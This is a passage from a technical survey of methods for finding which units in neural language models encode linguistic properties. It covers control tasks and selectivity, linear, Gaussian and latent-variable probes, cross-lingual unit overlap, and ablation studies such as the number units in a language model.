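To measure how well a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. Suppose "heads" gets the tag for determiners, DT. In "Ekeus heads for Baghdad" its real tag is VBZ, a present-tense verb, and in "the heads of two agencies" it is NNS, a plural noun. In the control task, the correct answer is DT both times. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word from its activations and memorising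 its tag. Hewitt and Liang drew the random tags with the same frequencies as the real ones, so that neither task is easier to get right by guessing.

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. High selectivity means that the probe does well on the real tags but cannot memorise arbitrary ones. The table shows results for English part-of-speech tagging from ELMo activations. The last row is from an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's word vectors.

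| Activations | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained LSTM | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the control task, so its small advantage on the real task could easily come from memorising. This is a good argument for linear probes, which Linguistic Correlation Analysis requires anyway because it ranks units by a single layer of weights. Shrinking the hidden layer also helped, but dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training, did not reliably help.

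Probes on ELMo's first layer are slightly more accurate than probes on its second layer, but less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, and that the probe uses the word's identity to guess the tag. The untrained LSTM nearly matches the second layer on accuracy, at 96.3% against 96.6%, but is much less selective. An accuracy of 96% on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned parts of speech.

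Two later studies criticise control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in a control task. The best model for a control task therefore only memorises tags, so the task is not much like language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that uses prompts instead of a classifier scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the study, although a different test had shown the opposite. The study concludes that the activations themselves may hold information about the control task, so control accuracy does not measure the probe alone.

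I think the second objection is right, and Hewitt and Liang's own comparison of ELMo layers supports it. 

Both layers use the same linear probe, so the 6-point difference in control accuracy can only come from the activations. Selectivity therefore depends on both how much the probe can memorise and how easily it can identify the word from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the tags to someone who already has the activations. This measure does not require tuning the probe for selectivity.

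A control task should also match the shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes whose targets depend partly on a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The equivalent for a tagger would be to shuffle the tags among occurrences of the same word. A probe could then beat the control only by using context.

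### Four pretrained models

Durrani and colleagues applied Linguistic Correlation Analysis to ELMo, BERT, XLNet (a transformer that learns to predict words in varying orders) and T-ELMo, a transformer version of ELMo. They pooled the layers, so a single probe could be used to select units from the whole model. With BERT's 9,984 units and 44 part-of-speech tags, this probe has about 439,000 weights.

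They also automated the choice of penalties, which they considered error-prone when done by hand. Their search picks the pair of penalties that maximises

S = 0.5 × (A_t − A_b) − 0.5 × (A_z − A_l)

Here A_t and A_b are the probe's accuracies when it keeps only the top or bottom 20% of units, A_z is its accuracy without penalties, and A_l is its accuracy with them. The search favors a large gap between A_t and A_b, and the same gap in the masking test then serves as evidence that the ranking works. A large gap is therefore partly a result of the search.

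To find the smallest sufficient set, they retrained the probe on the top 1% of units, then the top 2%, and so on, until its accuracy came within half a point of the full probe's. These are the results for BERT:

| Task | Tags | Units needed | Accuracy, all units | Accuracy, selected units | Selectivity, all units | Selectivity, selected units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 44 | 400 | 96.04 | 95.86 | 14.45 | 31.68 |
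| Semantic tags | 73 | 400 | 92.09 | 92.12 | 5.77 | 27.17 |
| Chunking | 22 | 1,000 | 95.01 | 94.99 | 16.30 | 29.19 |
| CCG supertags | 1,272 | 1,500 | 92.16 | 92.36 | 7.33 | 15.06 |

For part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe using 4% of BERT's units did as well as one using all of them. The other models needed similar numbers of units (368 to 430), although ELMo has only 3,072 in total. Supertagging needed 1,014 units in ELMo and 2,365 in T-ELMo, about a third of each network.

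Durrani and colleagues conclude that syntactic tasks need more units than lexical ones. The number of tags does not explain this, since chunking has the fewest tags but needs more units than part-of-speech tagging. The penalties might explain it, because a weaker L1 penalty spreads the weights over more units and gives a less sharp ranking. In BERT, the search chose an L1 strength of 0.001 for the part-of-speech and semantic tasks, 0.0001 for chunking and 0.00001 for supertagging, and the number of units rises in the same order. But the search may have chosen weaker penalties for chunking and supertagging because they really do need more units. Ranking the units for all four tasks with the same penalties would help to settle the question.

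The figure of 1,500 units for supertagging is probably too high. In a second experiment with a looser accuracy limit, 698 of BERT's units gave 91.73% accuracy, within half a point of the full probe.

Selectivity was higher with the smaller sets of units in every model and task. Durrani and colleagues take this as a sign that their selection works, but a probe with fewer inputs can memorise less, whichever units it gets. On part-of-speech tags in BERT, accuracy on the real task hardly changed, while accuracy on the control task fell from about 82% to 64%. The probe on the selected units has 17,600 weights instead of 439,000, and Hewitt and Liang had already found that restricting a probe raises its selectivity. Durrani and colleagues do not report selectivity for a random set of 400 units, which would show how much of the increase comes from the selection.

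### Layers and architectures

Since the probe chooses from all layers at once, Durrani and colleagues could count how many of the top units come from each. For part-of-speech and semantic tags, most came from the lower layers, and for supertags most came from the final layers. BERT was an exception, with top units in every layer for every task. Almost none of XLNet's top units came from its bottom layer of word vectors. XLNet also used fewer units per tag than the other models but about as many in total, so its units seem to be more specialised.

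They argue that one probe over all layers distinguishes the layers more clearly than a separate probe for each. In T-ELMo, for example, separate probes gave nearly the same part-of-speech accuracy on layers 1, 2 and 3, while the joint probe clearly favoured layer 1. The L1 penalty may partly explain this difference. Neighbouring transformer layers hold similar vectors, because each layer adds to the vector it receives, and an L1 penalty tends to pick one of several similar inputs. The joint probe may therefore favour layer 1 even if the other two carry almost the same information.

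### Weights depend on the scale of the activations

If two units carry the same information but one has activations ten times smaller, that unit needs a weight ten times larger to have the same effect on the probe's score. The penalties discourage large weights, so the probe will favour the unit with larger activations. Without penalties, the bias is towards the unit with smaller activations.

Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, showed that standardising units can substantially change which layers the top-ranked units come from. They repeated the part-of-speech analysis on BERT and XLNet after subtracting each unit's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. BERT's last layer went from contributing the fewest top units to being among the largest contributors. XLNet's layer of word vectors went from contributing none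 to contributing the most, and the first layer above it lost much of its share.

These results contradict the finding that XLNet's word vectors hardly matter for parts of speech. They are preliminary and cover one task, but they make any claim about layers doubtful unless it also holds for standardised activations. In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues recommend standardising activations before any probing of units. Sajjad, Alam and colleagues caution that a unit's variance may itself show how important the unit is to the model, and that standardising removes this signal.

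### Large weights on uninformative units

A probe can also give a large weight to a unit that is unrelated to the tag. Suppose unit 1 is the sum of a noun signal and unrelated noise, and unit 2 is the noise alone. The probe recovers the signal exactly by subtracting unit 2 from unit 1, with weights of 1 and −1. The units then tie for first place in the ranking, although unit 2 has the same average activation on nouns as on other words.

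Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode brain signals with linear classifiers. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, attribute the difficulty of interpreting the weights to correlated inputs, noise and the large number of inputs. One remedy, from Haufe and colleagues, converts the weights W into activation patterns A:

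A = Σ_x W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the inputs and Σ_ŝ is the covariance of the classifier's outputs. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses this formula to find which brain areas contributed to its decoder's decisions. In the example above, if the signal has variance 1 and the noise has variance 4, then

Σ_x W = [5 4; 4 4] × [1; −1] = [1; 0]

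and the output has variance 1, so the pattern is 1 for unit 1 and 0 for unit 2. The pattern shows which units vary with the probe's output, while the weights show which units the probe needs. Unit 2 is useful to the probe even though it carries no information about nouns on its own, so a ranking by weight is not wrong to include it. The mistake would be to call it a noun unit.

### Retraining and masking

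Retraining is a generous test, because the new probe can find information in units that the original one ignored. The 2022 study by Durrani and colleagues retrained probes on the top, random and bottom 5% of units for part-of-speech tags, and on 10% for chunking. In BERT they scored as follows:

| Task | All units | Top | Random | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (5%) | 96.16 | 95.92 | 94.12 | 93.20 |
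| Chunking (10%) | 95.09 | 94.99 | 92.57 | 91.60 |

About 500 random units come within 2.1 points of the full probe, and even the worst-ranked units come within 3 points. Durrani and colleagues conclude that many different subsets of units carry the same information. The phrase "the 400 part-of-speech units of BERT" is therefore misleading, since other sets of a similar size would do nearly as well. On chunking in BERT, the units they selected with Probeless, which ranks units by the difference in mean activation, did worse (90.36%) than random ones, possibly because many of the selected units carry the same information.

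A model can lose this redundancy with further training. After XLNet was trained to judge whether a sentence answers a question, a probe on its bottom 5% of units reached only 10.39% accuracy on part-of-speech tags, down from 91.20%, while a probe on its top 5% still reached 94.71%. The same training left the accuracy from BERT's bottom units almost unchanged, at 93.47%. Retraining the probe on low-ranked units can therefore help test how widely a model distributes a property.

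Masking, by contrast, makes the unselected units look worse than they are. When Durrani and colleagues kept a random 20% of BERT's units and masked the rest, part-of-speech accuracy was only 28.45%, but it was 94.12% when they retrained the probe on a random 5%. The masked probe keeps the weights it learned with all the units present, so it cannot compensate for the missing ones. The bottom units are bound to do badly in this test because their weights are small and hardly affect the probe's scores. For supertags in BERT, even the top 20% had only a small advantage over random units, 75.13% against 71.11%, so the ranking for that task is much less certain.

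Neither test changes anything in the translation or language model itself, because masking sets a unit to zero only in the copy of the activations that the probe receives. Antverg and Belinkov recommend evaluating a ranking with a method that differs in principle from the one that produced it, and masking a probe's inputs in the order of its own weights does not meet that standard. Dalvi and colleagues also zeroed the part-of-speech units inside a translation model, which damaged its translations less than zeroing the units they had ranked by correlation across separately trained models.

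## Probes that score small groups of units

A ranking scores each unit separately, so the top 50 units may all carry the same signal. To find a group that works well together, researchers have to score whole groups.

### The search for the best k units

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, set out the problem formally. Given a property such as tense and a number k, the task is to find the set C of k units that maximises

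Σ_n log p(v_n | h_C,n)

where v_n is the correct value for word n and h_C,n is that word's activation vector cut down to the units in C. The sum runs over words that the probe has not trained on. It rises as the probe assigns more probability to the correct values.

Finding the best set exactly requires a separate probe for every possible set. Choosing the best 10 of the tagger's 50 units would take about 10 billion probes, and there are about 10^79 ways to choose 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

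Greedy search trains far fewer probes. It trains 768 probes on one unit each, keeps the best unit, trains 767 probes that pair it with each remaining unit, and so on. For one property in one language, fifty steps require 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 probes, which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues round up to 50 × 768 = 38,400. Greedy search can also miss a pair of units that are informative only together, since neither would be chosen in the first step.

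### The Gaussian probe

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoid the retraining with a probe that they fit once, on all the units, and then cut down to any set. For each value v of the property, they fit a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the activation vectors of the words with that value. Its parameters are the mean of each unit and a covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each unit and the covariance of each pair. Bayes' rule turns the Gaussians into a classifier:

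p(v | h) = p(v) N(h; μ_v, Σ_v) / Σ_v′ p(v′) N(h; μ_v′, Σ_v′)

Here N is the Gaussian density, μ_v and Σ_v are the mean and covariance matrix for value v, and p(v) is the share of words with that value.

If variables are jointly Gaussian, any subset of them is Gaussian too, with the same means and covariances. A researcher can therefore get the probe for a set of units by deleting the other units' entries from the mean and their rows and columns from the covariance matrix. A linear probe does not allow this, because the best weight for one unit depends on which other units are present.

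The table gives invented parameters for three units and the two tenses. Both tenses have the same covariances to keep the arithmetic short, but the real probe fits them separately for each tense.

| Unit | Mean, present | Mean, past | Covariance with A | Covariance with B | Covariance with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 2 |

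Deleting the last row and the last column leaves the probe for units A and B. Its density for a word is proportional to e^(−q/2), where

q = (x² − 1.6xy + y²) / 0.36

and x and y are the distances of the word's two activations from the means. Take a verb with activation 0.5 on A and −0.5 on B. For the past tense, x and y are both −0.5, so q is 0.28. For the present tense, x is 0.5 and y is −0.5, so q is 2.5. The past density is about three times the present density, and if the tenses are equally common the probe gives the past a probability of 75%.

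Neither unit alone could have identified the tense, because the activation on A lies exactly halfway between its past-tense and present-tense means, and B has the same mean in both tenses. But A and B tend to rise and fall together, so when B is 0.5 below its mean, A should be about 0.4 below its own. That would put A at 0.6 for a past-tense verb and −0.4 for a present-tense one. The observed 0.5 fits the past tense much better.

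If the tenses were equally common, the probe on A alone would be right on 69% of words. Adding C leaves that at 69%, while adding B raises it to 80%. Greedy search would therefore choose A and then B, whereas a ranking by difference in mean activation would put B last.

The Gaussian probe can also use units that a linear probe cannot. If a unit stays near zero on present-tense verbs and takes large positive or negative values on past-tense verbs, no single threshold separates the tenses, but two Gaussians with different variances do so fairly well.

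One Gaussian over 768 units has 296,064 parameters, but the Irish data contain only 327 feminine training words. With fewer words than units, the raw covariance matrix has no inverse and the density is undefined. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore add a Bayesian prior that pulls each covariance estimate towards a matrix with no covariance between units. Their experiments on all languages took less than three days on one graphics processor.

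### Accuracy and mutual information

The probe's accuracy in Latin averaged slightly over 65% across properties. That sounds respectable, but always guessing the most common value also averages 65%. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore rely mainly on normalised mutual information (NMI):

NMI = (H(V) − H(V | h)) / H(V)

H(V) is the entropy of the property, meaning the uncertainty about its value, in bits, before the activations are known. H(V | h) is the uncertainty that remains once they are known, estimated as the average of the probe's −log₂ p(correct value) over test words. Two equally common tenses have an entropy of 1 bit. If a probe always assigns the correct tense a probability of 75%, the remaining uncertainty is 0.42 bits and the NMI is 0.58. If it ignores the activations and assigns each tense 50%, the NMI is zero. In Latin, the NMI was close to zero.

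NMI also penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a probe gives the correct tense a probability of 99% on nine words in ten but only 0.01% on the tenth, its accuracy is 90%, yet its average uncertainty is 1.34 bits and its NMI is −0.34. True mutual information is never negative, so a value below zero means the probe is badly calibrated.

An imperfect probe always overstates the remaining uncertainty, so the estimate is a lower bound on the mutual information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* concludes that researchers measuring information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. It also proves that BERT's vectors hold no more information about a tag than the sentence does. By the same reasoning, a single activation with enough decimal places might identify the sentence and so, in principle, the tag. The NMI of a small group of units therefore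 depends on what a particular kind of probe can extract, and so does any count of the units needed for a property.

The same study recommends comparing the estimate with one computed from vectors that depend only on the word's identity. For part-of-speech tags, BERT gave a higher estimate than this control in only five of eleven languages.

### Morphology in 36 languages

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the Gaussian probe to the final layer of multilingual BERT and to fastText, an older method that gives each word one vector of 300 numbers regardless of context. They took properties such as case, gender and tense from Universal Dependencies, selected 50 units greedily on the validation data, and scored them on the test data. They left out any property value with fewer than 100 distinct words in at least one part of the data, which removed mostly function words but also some rare inflections,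 such as the Spanish future tense.

On average, a property needed about 35 BERT units, compared with about 10 fastText units. With two units, fastText reached an NMI of 0.306, roughly twice BERT's, but the gap shrank to 0.053 with 50 units. Two BERT units were enough to separate the English present and past tenses fairly well. In the Indic languages, BERT was already ahead with two units.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues conclude that fastText concentrates morphological information in fewer units than BERT does. The difference is smaller relative to vector length, at 3.3% of fastText's units and 4.6% of BERT's. With 50 units, fastText encoded most properties better than BERT, except animacy, gender and number. Much of morphology is visible in a word's form, so a method without context can do well on it.

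These results cover only BERT's last layer. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained linear probes on whole layers of 25 models in six languages. Accuracy on inflection stayed above 90% at most depths in every language except Turkish, where it was 80% to 90%. Information about inflection is therefore available throughout these models, but the study did not test how few units are enough to recover it.

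### Units that are not Gaussian

Adding a unit can never remove information, but it can make the Gaussian probe worse. In plots of grammatical case for five randomly chosen languages, the NMI rose as the first units were added and then fell. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues attribute the fall to units whose activations do not follow a Gaussian distribution. They also found two fastText dimensions that were informative about grammatical number in Portuguese but did not look jointly Gaussian. The Gaussian probe had not favoured this pair, and they found it only by fitting a different distribution.

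For each group of units, they report the highest NMI that any subset of the group achieved, so their curve never shows these falls. This is legitimate for a lower bound, but it makes the figure of 35 units hard to interpret, because the curve would flatten whether the remaining units added nothing or the probe could no longer model them.

Antverg and Belinkov found that the Gaussian probe was sometimes less accurate than guessing the most common value. They also point out that greedy selection tends to skip an informative unit if the probe models it badly. For small groups, however, the Gaussian probe selected units well. A linear probe did better on those units than on the ones with the largest linear weights, and ranking by linear weights was better only for larger groups. The Gaussian probe also tends to memorise words, which inflates its accuracy but doesn't necessarily improve its selection.

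The Gaussian assumption is probably riskier in some newer models. Li and Subramani found activations of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. A few such values can dominate a unit's variance. Feed-forward neurons that are exactly zero on many words are not Gaussian either.

### One probe trained on many subsets

Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, keep the idea of a single training run but drop the Gaussian. Their probe is an ordinary linear classifier that learns to cope with missing units. It treats the set of available units C as a hidden variable and averages over all possible sets:

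p(v | h) = Σ_C p(v | h, C) p(C)

The sum has 2^768 terms for BERT, so they approximate it by sampling. At each training step, they draw five sets from a distribution q, set all other units to zero, and adjust the classifier's weights to raise the probability of the correct values. They also adjust q so that useful units appear more often. In full, training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

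Σ_n ( E_q[log p(v_n, C | h_n)] + H(q) )

The first term is the average over sets drawn from q. The second is the entropy of q, which discourages training from concentrating on a few sets.

There are two versions of q. Poisson sampling flips a separate weighted coin for each unit. Conditional Poisson sampling first draws the size of the set, with all sizes equally likely, and then draws a set of that size. The difference matters for small groups. With 768 fair coins, nearly every set would contain between 340 and 430 units, so the classifier would hardly ever train on sets of 10.

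Dalvi and colleagues' linear probe is the special case in which every draw contains all the units, which is why masking damages it so badly.

Stańczak and colleagues compared the probes on multilingual BERT, using 29 language-property pairs from six languages. For each set size, they drew 100 random sets of units. The table shows the averages.

| Probe | Measure | 10 units | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
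|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Poisson | NMI | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Poisson | NMI | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Linear | NMI | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Gaussian | NMI | −0.15 | −1.20 | −3.97 | −61.70 | −413.80 |
| Conditional Poisson | Accuracy | 66% | 73% | 78% | 86% | 92% |
| Poisson | Accuracy | 62% | 70% | 77% | 86% | 92% |
| Linear | Accuracy | 51% | 59% | 65% | 77% | 88% |
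| Gaussian | Accuracy | 69% | 80% | 84% | 88% | 88% |

The Gaussian probe has the highest accuracy up to 250 units, but its NMI is far below zero from 50 units on because it assigns very high probability to its wrong predictions. A few very poor results also lower its averages. The conditional Poisson probe had a higher NMI than the Gaussian probe in only 58% of the comparisons at 50 units, and in 99% at 250 units.

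Because the sets are random, the table measures how well each probe reads an arbitrary group, not how well it chooses one. With greedy selection, the conditional Poisson and Gaussian probes performed about equally on small groups, but the Gaussian performed much worse on larger ones. The conditional Poisson probe beat the linear probe at every size.

The conditional Poisson probe uses one set of weights for all subsets, so it underestimates what a small group of units contains. For six of the properties, Stańczak and colleagues also retrained a probe for every random set. With 50 units the retrained probes reached an NMI of 0.36, against 0.21 for the conditional Poisson probe, and with 250 units they reached 0.70, against 0.58. The conditional Poisson probe ran in minutes, however, while retraining took hours.

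### The same units in different languages

The selected units can be compared across languages because multilingual BERT uses the same 768 dimensions for every language. Among the top 30 units for grammatical number, Stańczak and colleagues found statistically significant overlap between Arabic, English, Polish, Portuguese and Russian. For case, the overlap was particularly strong between Russian and Polish.

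Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (*Same Neurons, Different Languages*, 2022) used the Poisson version of the probe to extend the comparison to 43 languages and 14 properties. They kept all forms of a word in the same part of the data, so that a probe could not score well on "ate" in the test by memorising "eat" in training. For each language and property, they selected 50 units in the last layer.

On average, two languages shared about 20% of their units, or 10 out of 50, while two random selections of 50 from 768 would share about three. The table gives the share of language pairs with significant overlap for six of the properties. XLM-R is another multilingual transformer, in two sizes.

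| Property | Language pairs | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R, base | XLM-R, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Part of speech | 861 | 4% | 27% | 70% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |
| Mood | 105 | 0% | 7% | 5% |

Overlap was usually lower for properties with many possible values, and higher between closely related languages and for languages with more training text. The study also concludes that the larger XLM-R shares fewer units than the smaller one, and attributes this to small models having to reuse what they learn. The table shows less sharing in the larger model for gender and tense, but more for number and part of speech, which make up nearly half of the pairs tested. A wider layer has less overlap by chance, so a smaller overlap can still be significant.

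The amount of overlap also depends on the selection method. In Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, the Gaussian probe rarely selected the same units across languages, unlike selection by difference in mean activation. They also found that in XLM-R the top units for different properties usually overlapped more than expected by chance, which may mean some units encode several properties.

Greedy selection probably understates how many units languages share. If two units carry nearly the same information, the second adds almost nothing once the first is in the group, so the search skips it. A model could encode grammatical number in the same ten units for French and Spanish, and the search might still pick a different five for each language.

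In *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024) fine-tuned versions of BLOOM, a multilingual language model, saved at different points in its training. They trained each version to tag parts of speech in English and tested it on other languages. Across language pairs, the overlap of the top 50 units correlated with tagging performance at 0.61, 0.64 and 0.53 in models of three sizes.

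The correlation does not show that shared units cause the transfer. In the two smaller models, one saved version had almost no overlap and near-random performance on other languages, but it had also become worse in English. General damage to the model would lower both overlap and performance on other languages. Evidence from interventions is more direct, and *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) found that languages share agreement-sensitive units in models that predict the next word.

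### Redundancy and use

If a probe predicts a property nearly as well from 35 units as from 768, those 35 are sufficient for the probe, but other groups may be too, as with parts of speech in BERT. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish normal sentences from versions with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. An L1 penalty cut the input to about 10 units from all the layers of a model, 0.01% of the total, and the probe still worked well on a standard test of grammar. Random groups of the same size also performed well above chance, although they fell further behind the selected units as the groups shrank.

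Image models show the same redundancy. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) found in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* that a probe on a random 20% of one layer's units came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on a ten-class task. Different random picks gave almost the same result. The effect weakened when they made the layer narrower and retrained the model, so it seems to depend on spare width.

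Redundancy is limited in the morphology data. The latent-variable study's retrained probes reached an NMI of 0.36 on random groups of 50 units, 0.70 on 250 random units, and 0.81 on all 768, so selection matters when only 50 units are used. One could measure redundancy directly by removing the 50 selected units, repeating the search on the remaining 718, and checking how far the score falls.

A group of units can also be sufficient for a probe without the model relying on it. Antverg and Belinkov set units of multilingual BERT to zero in ranked order and checked whether the model still predicted the same words. In most cases, they could zero about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2, and 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the predictions. The first units they zeroed included the 50 they had ranked highest for the property.

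## Removing or changing units inside the model

Unlike probing, ablation changes the activations inside the running model, so it can test whether the model needs a unit. The result depends on the unit, the value that replaces its activation, how many units change at once, whether the model is retrained afterwards, and which outputs are scored.

### What to write in place of an activation

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compared the common replacement values in GPT-2 Small. Li and Janson ablated attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed on sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the next word should be "John". The table applies their definitions to one unit at the word "Baghdad". The last column gives the damage they measured in GPT-2 for the median component,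 as a multiple of the damage from the mildest method.

| Ablation | New activation at "Baghdad" | Relative damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 9.0 |
| Resampling | the unit's activation on another input, chosen at random | 5.6 |
| Mean | the unit's average activation over a dataset | 3.0 |
| Counterfactual | its activation when a person's name replaces "Baghdad" | 1.1 |
| Optimal | the constant that does the least damage, which gradient descent finds | 1.0 |

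Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can do harm. Deletion removes the information the activation carried about the input. Spoofing adds false information, either because the new value belongs to a different input or because it conflicts with the rest of the network's activations. The optimal constant carries no information about the input, so it deletes as much as zero does, and any further damage from zeroing must be spoofing. For the median component, this further damage was 89% of the total damage from zeroing.

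The replacement value also affects which components look important. Li and Janson ranked components by the damage from replacing each one. The ranking from zeroing had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking from counterfactual replacement, compared with 0.83 for the mean and 0.91 for the optimal constant. These figures come from whole heads and blocks on one task, so the gaps may be smaller for single units.

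Setting units to zero does so much damage because zero has no special meaning for most of them. If a hidden-state dimension averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, zero is ten standard deviations from its usual value, and the layers above have never received anything like it. But zero is an ordinary value for a feed-forward neuron that is zero on most words, and a network trained with dropout has also processed zeros during training.

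The mean is not always a typical value either. The verb unit Dalvi and colleagues found is strongly positive on present-tense verbs and strongly negative on past-tense ones, so its mean over all verbs may be a value it rarely takes. Resampling always gives a value the unit does take, but it may be the value for the wrong tense.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resampling ablation delete only the information that varies across the dataset. A researcher can therefore run a narrower test by using a narrower set of words. Replacing a unit's activation with its mean over all words removes any evidence that "Baghdad" is a name, while using its mean over names keeps that evidence and removes only what separates places from people and organisations.

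When a researcher ablates several units at once and resamples each from a different word, two units that always have the same sign may end up with opposite signs. Taking both values from the same word avoids this.

### Erasing word-vector dimensions, with and without retraining

In an early study of taggers, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, trained small networks on part-of-speech tagging, entity recognition and chunking. Each network read a window of five words, represented by vectors of 50 numbers, and had two hidden layers of 50 units. The researchers set one dimension of the word vectors to zero at a time and scored its importance as

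I(d) = average over words of (loss with d at zero − loss) / loss

where the loss is −log P(correct tag). The formula in the paper has the two terms of the difference the other way round, but the published scores only fit this version. Some of them exceed 100, and the printed formula can never exceed 1.

The score is relative to the original loss, so words with a low original loss dominate it. If the probability of the correct tag falls from 99% to 95%, the score is 4.1, although the predicted tag stays the same. If it falls from 10% to 5%, the score is only 0.3.

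With word vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, dimension 31 was by far the most important for almost every task. When Li and colleagues removed it and retrained the networks, dimension 26 became the most important. Importance spread across the other dimensions only after they removed both. The table shows tagging accuracy in per cent, including results for word2vec, another source of fixed vectors.

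| Word vectors and training | Part of speech | Entities | Chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, all dimensions | 91.2 | 95.4 | 92.1 |
| GloVe, without 31 | 91.5 | 95.4 | 92.1 |
| GloVe, without 31 and 26 | 91.4 | 95.9 | 92.3 |
| GloVe, with dropout | 85.7 | 95.3 | 90.7 |
| word2vec, all dimensions | 91.1 | 95.4 | 91.8 |
| word2vec, with dropout | 88.9 | 95.2 | 89.3 |

The trained network therefore relied heavily on dimension 31, although a network could learn just as well from the other 49 dimensions. Ablation without retraining measures how much a trained network relies on a dimension, while ablation with retraining measures how well a network can learn without it, so the two can give opposite results for the same dimension. The magnitudes of both dimensions correlate with word frequency. Li and colleagues conclude that the taggers use frequency when it is available but can perform the task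 without it.

Dropout spread importance more evenly across dimensions, which makes sense because a network cannot rely on an input that regularly disappears during training. Low scores for every unit may therefore reflect how the tagger was trained more than the task. In the part-of-speech network, importance was also lower and more even in the higher layers than in the word vectors, so ablating any one unit near the output did less harm.

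### Number and syntax units in a language model

Lakretz and colleagues zeroed the language model's units one at a time, without retraining, and found two, 776 and 988, that keep the subject's number until the verb. They tested whether the model still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, using 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. The table shows accuracy for some of their sentence types. A dash means accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

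| Sentence | Full model | Unit 776 zeroed | Unit 988 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| the boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |

Lakretz and colleagues found that removing unit 776 lowers accuracy only for plural subjects, while removing unit 988 lowers it only for singular ones. These selective effects are much better evidence that each unit has a specific role than a general drop in accuracy would be. They also replicated their main findings in models with other random seeds.

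The results also depended on the choice of test sentences. On a set of natural sentences from an earlier study, zeroing unit 776 cut accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%. Zeroing unit 988, the singular unit, had no comparable effect, so an experiment on natural text alone would have missed it.

Ablating any single unit did not affect accuracy on the short sentences, yet the model must represent the subject's number there too. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier on all the units except 776 and 988. The classifier correctly predicted the subject's number for a few words, but once another noun appeared, it predicted that noun's number instead. They then zeroed the ten second-layer units that track the most recent noun's number, none of which they had found by ablating units one at a time. Accuracy on the short sentences fell significantly more than it did for 1,000 random groups of the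 same size.

Lakretz and colleagues found unit 1150 and the other syntax units by a different method. They trained a regression probe to predict how many phrases are still open at each word, using sentences chosen so that this number did not simply rise with the word's position. The probe explained 85% of the variance on new sentences. The researchers kept the units whose weights lay more than three standard deviations from the mean and zeroed them as a group. On sentences with an intervening noun, zeroing this group hurt performance significantly more than zeroing random groups in four of five tests (p < 0.04) and narrowly missed significance in the fifth (p = 0.052). The probe only identifies candidate units, and the ablation tests whether the model uses them.

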